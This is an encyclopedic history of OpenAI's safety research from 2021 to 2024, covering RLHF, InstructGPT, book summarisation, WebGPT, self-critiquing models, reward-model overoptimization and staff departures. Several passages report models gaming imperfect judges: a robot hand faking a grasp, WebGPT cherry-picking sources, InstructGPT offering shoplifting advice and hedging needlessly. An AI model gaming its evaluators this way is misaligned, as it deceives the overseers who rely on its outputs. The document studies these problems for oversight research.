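# OpenAI's internal safety research from 2021 to 2024

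## The safety teams OpenAI had at the start of 2021

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and now develops the GPT language models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Between 2021 and 2024 its staff published a lot of research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. They used human judgments to train models to follow instructions, graded mathematical reasoning one step at a time, tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, and asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release. Many of those who led this work later left the company.

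This history repeatedly raises the questions of whether the research shaped the products OpenAI sold and how much it depended on leaders who then left. The answers bear on how much good a safety-minded person can do inside a company that builds the most advanced AI.

### Training a model on human judgments

Alignment means making an AI system do what the people responsible for it intend. A language model does not arrive in that state. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting the next word of text from the internet, and a likely next word is often not part of a helpful answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, list what users got as a result: made-up facts, toxic text, ignored instructions. (Theirs is the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.)

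The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In the simplest kind, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. But this method penalises a harmless choice of word much as it penalises an invented fact, and the model learns to copy bad examples along with the good.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the model answer with a judgment. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to summarise posts from the website Reddit. People saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one. From tens of thousands of such choices a second model, the reward model, learned to give any summary a score, r. The scores have to fit the choices people made, according to this rule:

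probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

As with chess ratings, the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by one point, and 88% when they differ by two.

Then the language model trains against the reward model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The danger is that the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it has already seen, so enough training pressure can turn up strange text that scores well. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

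R = r − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to summary y of post x, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that has become far more likely than it was under the starting model loses points, however well it scores. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how the wider set of techniques that developers now apply after a model's initial training developed around this recipe.

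RLHF depends on people being able to judge the outputs they compare, and nobody can reliably rate the summary of a book they have not read. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided, and OpenAI's researchers were working on it well before 2021. An early paper on the problem, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues, suggested combining a few expensive, trustworthy checks with many cheaper, imperfect ones. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) separates two obstacles: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate. RLHF reduces the expense but does not make complex behaviour easier to evaluate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still treats scalable oversight as an unsolved problem.

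### From Christiano to Leike

RLHF at OpenAI started with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behaviour looked better. Most of the standard tasks took no more than five hours of a person's time, with feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had written a scoring rule. The main advance was how little human time the method needed. Paul Christiano, who led the project, recalls that most machine-learning researchers had thought it impractical to train on expensive human evaluations.

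"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was a joint project with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where three of the paper's six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked. Paul Christiano had considered starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people from the start.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and applied the method to language. He wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In 2018 he built up a larger team, whose first RLHF results came out the next year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the method on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model could continue a story in a chosen style,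 and people preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. It did less well at summarizing articles. After 60,000 comparisons, it had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from them. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and some labelers seem to have rewarded copying because they took it as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team, by then called Reflection. Its 2020 summarisation paper tried to fix the problems with the earlier work. The researchers worked closely with the labelers, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and tracking how often the labelers agreed with them. On a choice between two summaries, labelers came to agree with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The results also improved. People preferred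 the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation.

Christiano described the team's plans in a recruiting post from autumn 2020, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. The team had seven people and hoped to add one or two. A fifth of its effort went to applying basic alignment methods to the API, the paid service through which outside developers used GPT-3. Three fifths went to tasks too hard for people to evaluate, chiefly summarising texts longer than the trainers had time to read, and the last fifth went to conceptual research. Ideas were supposed to move from conceptual research to the hard tasks and then to the API, where they would reach customers. Christiano also gave recruits a commercial reason for optimism,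 arguing that because GPT-3 was already on sale, its misalignment hurt OpenAI's revenue.

He left at the end of January 2021. Leike, who had come from DeepMind, took charge of the team. In a post on his arrival, which VentureBeat later quoted, he said he looked forward to building on OpenAI's reward modelling. Ryan Lowe, one of the original seven, came to lead the work of putting RLHF into production, and that group became a separate team.

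The credits on the papers show how the team's leadership changed. Stiennon and colleagues name Christiano as team lead. A year later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) credits Leike and Christiano with jointly managing the team. By early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues list Leike and Lowe as the leads. Christiano is still among the primary authors, and a footnote gives his new affiliation.

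### Who left and who stayed

Christiano's exit was one of many. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Those who left included Daniela Amodei, vice president of safety and policy; Jack Clark, the policy director; Chris Olah, who led interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3. OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called safety a company-wide priority and a key part of her new job.

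The announcement described an amicable parting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* says more bluntly that the founders objected to the more commercial course OpenAI took after Microsoft became involved in 2019.

Christiano's reasons for leaving were mostly different. In *AMA*, in the spring of 2021, he said that he wanted to return to theory and would probably have gone sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the team. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to do that work. But he also said that the timing was not a complete coincidence, because many of the colleagues he used to talk to had gone, which made staying less worthwhile. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment work. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company,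 and its safety and security committee, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported.

The most detailed insider's count of OpenAI's safety researchers after the departures of 2020 and 2021 is in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton published in August 2022. Hilton wrote that it was a misconception that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Apart from interpretability, the main alignment group at the time of the split was the seven-person Reflection team. Four of the seven were still at OpenAI, and none was at Anthropic. The departures hurt interpretability research more. Several members of Olah's team had stayed, but most of them had moved to other work, and most of the research had stopped. Across the company, Hilton counted roughly 100 researchers working on capabilities (making AI more able), 30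 on alignment and 15 on policy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the web forum where Hilton's post appeared, replied that the seven-person count was literally true but misleading. He said many people who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety worked in other jobs, often in engineering. As Habryka understood it, this wider group had strong disagreements with the leadership, mostly over safety, and a large part of it left around the time Amodei did, some for Anthropic. Another commenter, a former employee, connected many of the departures with resistance to decisions that sped up AI development.

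The summarisation paper's author list supports Habryka. Seven of its nine authors are marked as primary authors, and those are Hilton's seven. Dario Amodei is one of the other two. Whether anyone from alignment went to Anthropic depends on whether the count includes Amodei, the executive above the team, who had also helped to start the RLHF work. Hilton later added a line to the post conceding that the figure did not give a complete picture.

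The figure of 30 is also disputed because it includes the people who worked on InstructGPT and similar projects. A critic in the same discussion considered much of that capabilities work and guessed that the equivalent of about ten people worked full-time on safety. That would still be more than the seven in 2020.

In a March 2026 note, Hilton warned that many of the post's claims are no longer true of OpenAI, that he no longer holds many of its opinions, and that the company and its leaders are prone to misleading statements "designed to obscure the truth". The headcounts are probably still reliable, because they describe August 2022, Leike and Lowe both commented on a draft, and Hilton did not single them out in his note. The post's praise of OpenAI's leaders deserves much less weight, especially since Altman and Murati had reviewed the draft.

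Silence from former employees is also poor evidence. In a May 2024 statement that Fortune (2024) reproduced, Hilton disclosed that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI about a year earlier. He signed only to keep equity he had already earned, and the agreement barred him from mentioning that it existed.

### How to test for influence and dependence

Evidence that a piece of research reached a product comes in three grades. The strongest is documented use, where OpenAI states in a product document, such as a release announcement or a system card (its published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards), that the method went into the product. This still relies on the company's word, and OpenAI has some reason to advertise that its safety research is useful. The next grade is shared staff, where the same people are credited on both the research and the product.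 For instance, Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang led the book-summarising project and were also the first two names on the InstructGPT paper. Shared staff shows only that know-how could have carried over. The lowest grade is no public trace, meaning neither of the above. It does not prove that OpenAI dropped the idea, since the company publishes only part of how it trains its models.

Dependence on leaders is harder to measure, but three tests are who wrote the work, what happened after a handover, and whether other people were doing the same thing anyway. By these tests, RLHF up to 2021 depended fairly little on its leaders. Christiano co-wrote every one of the papers from 2017 to 2022, but with many colleagues. The work continued after Irving left and then after Christiano did. Outside OpenAI, Böhm and colleagues were already using human ratings to train summarisers in 2019, as Ziegler and colleagues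 acknowledged, and DeepMind had been involved from the beginning.

The last two tests can make the company look better than it should, however. Research takes a year or more to appear, so the first papers after a leader goes often come from that leader's plans. The book summaries of 2021 and InstructGPT in 2022 were both on Christiano's list in autumn 2020. Projects that began after the departure are better evidence of what a team can do alone, and for Leike's team those came later. Parallel work elsewhere can also mislead. Anthropic was soon publishing on aligned language assistants too, but with people who had just left OpenAI, so its early papers are little evidence of what the field would have done without them.

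## Training GPT-3 to follow instructions, 2021 to January 2022

InstructGPT took RLHF from summarising, a single task, to almost anything a customer might type.

### Why a text predictor ignores requests

GPT-3 treated a request as text to continue. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports Leike's example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might well respond with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old, which would be a sensible continuation if the line came from a list of essay questions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike described GPT-3 as guessing how the text would continue if it appeared "on a random webpage". InstructGPT answered the Moon landing request by saying that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

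GPT-3 could often do a task if the user found the right wording. The usual method was a few-shot prompt, which puts several worked examples before the request so that a proper answer becomes the most likely continuation. To give GPT-3 a fair chance in their tests, Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for the best prompt of this kind, and Almeida's worked better. OpenAI's announcement of the new models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

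### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them at least about 75% of the time.

The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts that looked like instructions. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 such prompts, so the contractors wrote the early prompts too, basing some on the uses customers had described when applying for API access. OpenAI trained a first model on these demonstrations and released it on the API in January 2021. Customers then typed instructions into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and this gave the researchers the real instructions they needed. A notice there told customers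 that OpenAI might train on their prompts. The researchers filtered out personal details and took at most about 200 prompts from each customer.

The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, and contractors supplied nearly nine in ten of those prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the full set for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people preferred its answers when training continued.

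Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of which came from customers. Rankings yield a lot of comparisons for the effort, since four answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these pairs to score any answer y to a prompt x. Its training minimised this loss:

loss(θ) = −[1 / (K choose 2)] · E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

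θ is the reward model's parameters, r_θ is the score it gives, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred and y_l is the other answer. E is an average over the labelers' comparisons. σ is the function from the summarisation work that turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability. K is the number of answers in a ranking, and (K choose 2) is the number of pairs they form. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

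Suppose a labeler prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model gives A two points and B one. From this one-point gap, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A, so the loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Widening the gap to three points would cut the loss to 0.05. If the labeler had instead preferred B, which the model gave only a 27% chance, the loss with the original one-point gap would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss, so gaps stay large only where labelers choose consistently.

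When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each answer appears in several pairs. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. In a separate check, reward models predicted 72% of the choices of the labelers they had learned from and 70% of the choices of other labelers. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a better reward model could have gained little on this data.

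Reinforcement learning, the last step, needed no new human labels. The supervised model (the one trained on demonstrations) answered about 31,000 customer prompts, roughly eight times each, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, then trained the model on those scores. It maximised this objective:

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π_RL(x)]

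Here φ stands for the language model's parameters, π_RL for the probabilities that the model in training assigns to text, and π_SFT for those of the supervised model. The first average is over the answers the model writes. The reward for each answer is its score minus the drift penalty from the summarisation work, with drift measured from the supervised model. The team set β to 0.02, so an answer 1,000 times as likely as under the supervised model loses about 0.14 points. People rated the results poorly when β was 0 and when it was 2.

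The second average runs over passages from GPT-3's original training text, and γ, set to 27.8, controls its weight. This term rewards the model for remaining good at predicting ordinary text. The team added it because reinforcement learning on customers' prompts had made the model worse at standard academic tests, a loss that alignment researchers call an alignment tax. Customers may choose an unaligned model if the aligned one is less capable. Raising β a hundredfold did not restore the lost performance, but mixing in the old text recovered much of it. The scores below, out of 100, are for the 175-billion-parameter model on two tests of reading comprehension, SQuAD and DROP.

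| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning without the old text | With the old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, few-shot prompt | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, few-shot prompt | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The fix worked well when the prompt contained examples, but without them the score on DROP barely recovered. Reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause of the low score, because a model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8 on DROP without examples.

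Training the largest model to follow instructions took far less computing than training GPT-3 itself: 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the demonstrations and 60 for the reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

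### How the models did

The main test used prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations, so the rankings and reinforcement learning added a lot.

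InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of the 40 people who had supplied its training data and were now grading it. To check, the team hired more labelers who had produced no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They came from the same two companies as the first group, so the result is weak evidence about what the wider public would prefer.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, probably because academic tasks are mostly ones a computer can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

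InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time versus 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is less firm. In the March 2022 version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the version for the NeurIPS conference they wrote only "more often". They also thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated the gains.

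The safety results were mixed. To measure toxicity, the team had the models complete sentence openings, many of them unpleasant. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic completions than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful one, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, with average scores of 0.40 and 0.29 respectively on an automatically scored scale from 0 to 1. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, which lowered toxicity only when the user asked for that.

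The team found no significant improvement in bias. Its tests compared the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, such as one that calls a mechanic "he" and one that calls the mechanic "she". An unbiased model should assign both the same probability. InstructGPT's probabilities were about as uneven as GPT-3's, and became more uneven when it was told to be respectful.

Some of InstructGPT's faults seem to have come from its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. OpenAI had instructed labelers to reward humility about uncertain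 matters, and the reward model had apparently learned to reward hedging in general.

The team told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues described the evaluation priorities as what they really cared about. The mismatch shows in one of their samples, where GPT-3 responded to a request for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught by rambling into a list of other questions, while InstructGPT gave usable advice. To train the model to refuse, the team would have had to decide which requests it should refuse and for which customers, and they left those hard decisions to later work.

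### Whose preferences the model learned

InstructGPT learned which answers to give from human judgments, so it matters whose judgments they were. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 to a particular group, and they did not claim that this was the right group.

The labelers had the most direct influence. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. More than 96% of the data was in English. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money the team usually had only one person rank the answers to a prompt, so it often could not see where others would have disagreed. A reward model trained on such data tends towards the average view, which can be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority.

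VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text generating models* cited earlier research that found that people from different backgrounds disagree about what is toxic, and that the average annotator is likely to mark phrases in African-American Vernacular English as toxic. OpenAI had not studied whether its labelers brought that bias into InstructGPT.

But OpenAI's researchers influenced the labelers' judgments. They wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and hired labelers partly for agreeing with them. Customers also shaped the model, since their prompts set the tasks. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. A customer's wishes may differ from those of the people who use the customer's app. For example, a company might want text that keeps users on its site as long as possible.

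A better training method would still rely on human comparisons, so someone would have to decide who makes them and what instructions they follow. In the paper's discussion, Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that could adapt to the values of different groups, but added that no system can satisfy everyone at once.

### From beta test to default

OpenAI offered its instruction-following models in beta on the API for over a year. In November 2021, when it removed the API's waiting list, OpenAI (2021) listed the "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements. On 27 January 2022 it made InstructGPT the default, though customers could still choose the original GPT-3. In its announcement, OpenAI called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

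Customers were already sending about half the API's traffic through InstructGPT before the switch, according to VentureBeat. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the outlet that safer and more aligned models were "doing much better" in the market. Cost was probably one reason. OpenAI charged by the length of prompts and answers, and a user pointed out in the forum post *New GPT3 Impressive Capabilities* that instruct models needed shorter prompts and let customers pick smaller, cheaper versions. The user guessed that a savvy customer might pay 10 to 50 times less. This is one person's estimate, but it fits Christiano's 2020 argument that misalignment was costing OpenAI revenue.

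The announcement described RLHF at length, but according to a footnote, the API models were trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. OpenAI promised to describe that method in a later publication. Most readers assumed that the models on sale had gone through all three steps of RLHF.

OpenAI explained its training methods in the autumn of 2022, in an index of models for researchers. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001, an InstructGPT model based on GPT-3, and its successor text-davinci-002 with a procedure it named FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 used PPO with a reward model. The excerpt from OpenAI's index in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation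 Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) matches this account for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

Outside researchers had wrongly assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, reports that its writer had spent months discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom objected. In a later thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant called the episode a definitive case of lying. Another replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but had made the mistake easy and done little as an organisation to correct it, although individual researchers did. The documents better support the second view, since the footnote was there on the day of the release. Still, a company that wanted customers and researchers to understand its models would have put the footnote's information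 in the main text.

The documented use in January 2022 covers human demonstrations and human ratings, but not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may still have had some indirect effect. Leike said the top-rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", and if some of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, FeedME would have passed on part of what they had learned. OpenAI has not said whether any were. It later used the full method directly for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT.

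The early models are no longer available; OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw its older completion models, including davinci-instruct-beta, on 4 January 2024. The method has outlasted them, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* still teaches instruction tuning as the first step after a model's initial training, before any training on preferences or on mathematics and code. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the simpler alternatives to PPO, learns from the comparisons without having the model write new answers during training. In an evaluation cited in *Large Language Models* (2026), with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%.

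### Two authors who had already left

Two of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, Christiano and Amanda Askell, had left OpenAI before the paper came out. Askell had gone to Anthropic, where she led the 2021 paper from which InstructGPT took its three criteria for an aligned model (helpful, honest and harmless). Christiano left in the same month that the first instruct model reached customers, so he did not help run the following year of work. The other 18, including Ouyang and Wu, were still at OpenAI when the paper came out, which probably explains why the project survived the departure of Christiano, who had planned it.

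## Supervising answers that people cannot easily check, 2021 to 2022

RLHF teaches a model to produce whatever its judges approve of, including things they approve of by mistake. OpenAI had seen this in the 2017 experiments, when a robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. A model that writes text has many more ways to fool a judge. A judge with only a few minutes may reward a summary that leaves out the main event, or an explanation that includes an invented fact.

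Between September 2021 and October 2022, OpenAI researchers published three studies of ways to help people judge answers that are hard to check, and a fourth that measured the effects of training a model too hard against an imperfect judge.

### Summarising whole books

Labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so Wu and colleagues split the task into smaller ones. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined 10 to 13 of those summaries for the same model to summarise again, and repeated this, usually for three rounds, until a single summary covered the whole book. The model also received its summaries of the text just before, so that it could follow the story.

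Labelers only had to compare summaries of a single passage or of a batch of summaries joined together. Reading and summarising a whole book took them over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. The training was otherwise standard RLHF. Comparisons took about a third as long to collect as demonstrations.

To test the model, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which had been in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read and summarized each book, and rated the model's summaries and each other's out of seven. The best model got a six for just over 5% of its summaries and a five for just over 15%. Its summaries often read like lists of events, and on average they were much worse than the human ones.

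Some of the errors came from splitting the text into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for their hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A clue in a mystery novel may also look too minor to include in a summary until the ending explains it.

The method made supervision far cheaper, but labelers judging the later rounds had little chance of catching such mistakes, because their instructions were to compare each summary with the text the model had been given rather than with the book. Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to consult the book, but their models could not take in enough text at once. Training on the later rounds was also disappointing, since a model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained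 on all the rounds.

### Answers with sources attached

Facts are hard to judge for a different reason: checking them can take research and expertise. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 do the research and show its sources. They gave it a text-only web browser in which it could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and save quotations. It then wrote an answer based on the quotations. Labelers could check whether the sources supported the answer, which is much easier than finding out from scratch whether the answer is true.

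The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. People preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with the sources removed in the Reddit comparison to make it fairer.

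Sampling produced most of the gain over imitation. People preferred the best-of-64 model to one trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, but they preferred a model trained with reinforcement learning to the same baseline 58% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the best model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

However, Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that rewarding WebGPT for convincing sources encouraged it to cherry-pick them, and they saw early signs of this in its tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When asked whether you will succeed at something if you dream of doing it and make a wish, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, whereas GPT-3 had declined to comment. Citations also make a wrong answer look more authoritative. The team suggested training models to look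 for evidence on both sides, as in debate.

The paper's acknowledgements help with the question of how much the work depended on people who left. They credit Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy. The people who led the work, among them OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, were still at the company when the paper came out. So the idea came partly from departed leaders, but OpenAI could carry it out without them. (Whether WebGPT also sped up AI development later became a matter of dispute.)

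### A model that points out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries, including its own. The model learned by imitating critiques that labelers had written. In one example, a summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

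The researchers then asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the summaries were written by the model, labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of seven, while those who saw critiques found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

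A higher count could mean that labelers were accepting bad critiques. To check, the researchers had some labelers write summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw. Other labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The labelers who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest.

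This is good evidence that critiques help, but the help was limited. Most of the additional flaws labelers found were minor, and many were omissions. Even with critiques, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws, which are the study's closest equivalent to flaws hidden by a model trying to deceive its judges.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could explain all the flaws it could detect. They chose the better of two answers using either the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether each answer was flawed or the severity of the critiques it wrote. The verdicts led to better choices, and the gap did not clearly shrink as models got larger. The models apparently detected flaws that they could not or did not describe. This is a problem for oversight because a person has to take a verdict on trust when the model does not state a flaw they can check.

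Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. The researchers did not know whether this would still hold once models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the answers and the critiques. OpenAI came back to the idea in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in code.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

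Better judging produces a better reward model, but still an imperfect one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can be optimized for a high score from a reward model before its answers get worse. This decline is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

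Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. When they then optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell.

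They plotted the gold score against how far the language model had moved from where it started. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log ratio from InstructGPT's drift penalty, averaged over the answers the new model writes:

KL = E[log(π(y|x) / π_init(y|x))]

Here π is the optimised model and π_init the starting one. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. Gao and colleagues defined d = √KL and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score R, measured relative to the starting model:

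best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both, α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first and β how strongly over-optimisation drags them back down. The values come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in InstructGPT's training.)

Suppose that for best-of-n sampling α = 1 and β = 0.25. These numbers are invented to keep the sums easy.

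| d | R(d) = d(1 − 0.25d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 |

The answers are best at d = 2. By d = 4 they are no better than the starting model's, and beyond that they are worse, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

Best-of-n sampling needs many samples to get that far. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 2 means choosing from about 150 answers and reaching d = 4 means choosing from about 24 million. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the KL divergence does not slow down in this way and grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, a distance that would take best-of-n around 60,000 samples.

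Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after looking only at data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still fitted.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so training could go further before the answers got worse. In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which increases quickly as β shrinks. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

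The result for the drift penalty was more surprising, since OpenAI had been using it to guard against this problem. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. For any given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings. Collecting new human judgments during training looked more promising. If training is split into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k under some simplifying assumptions.

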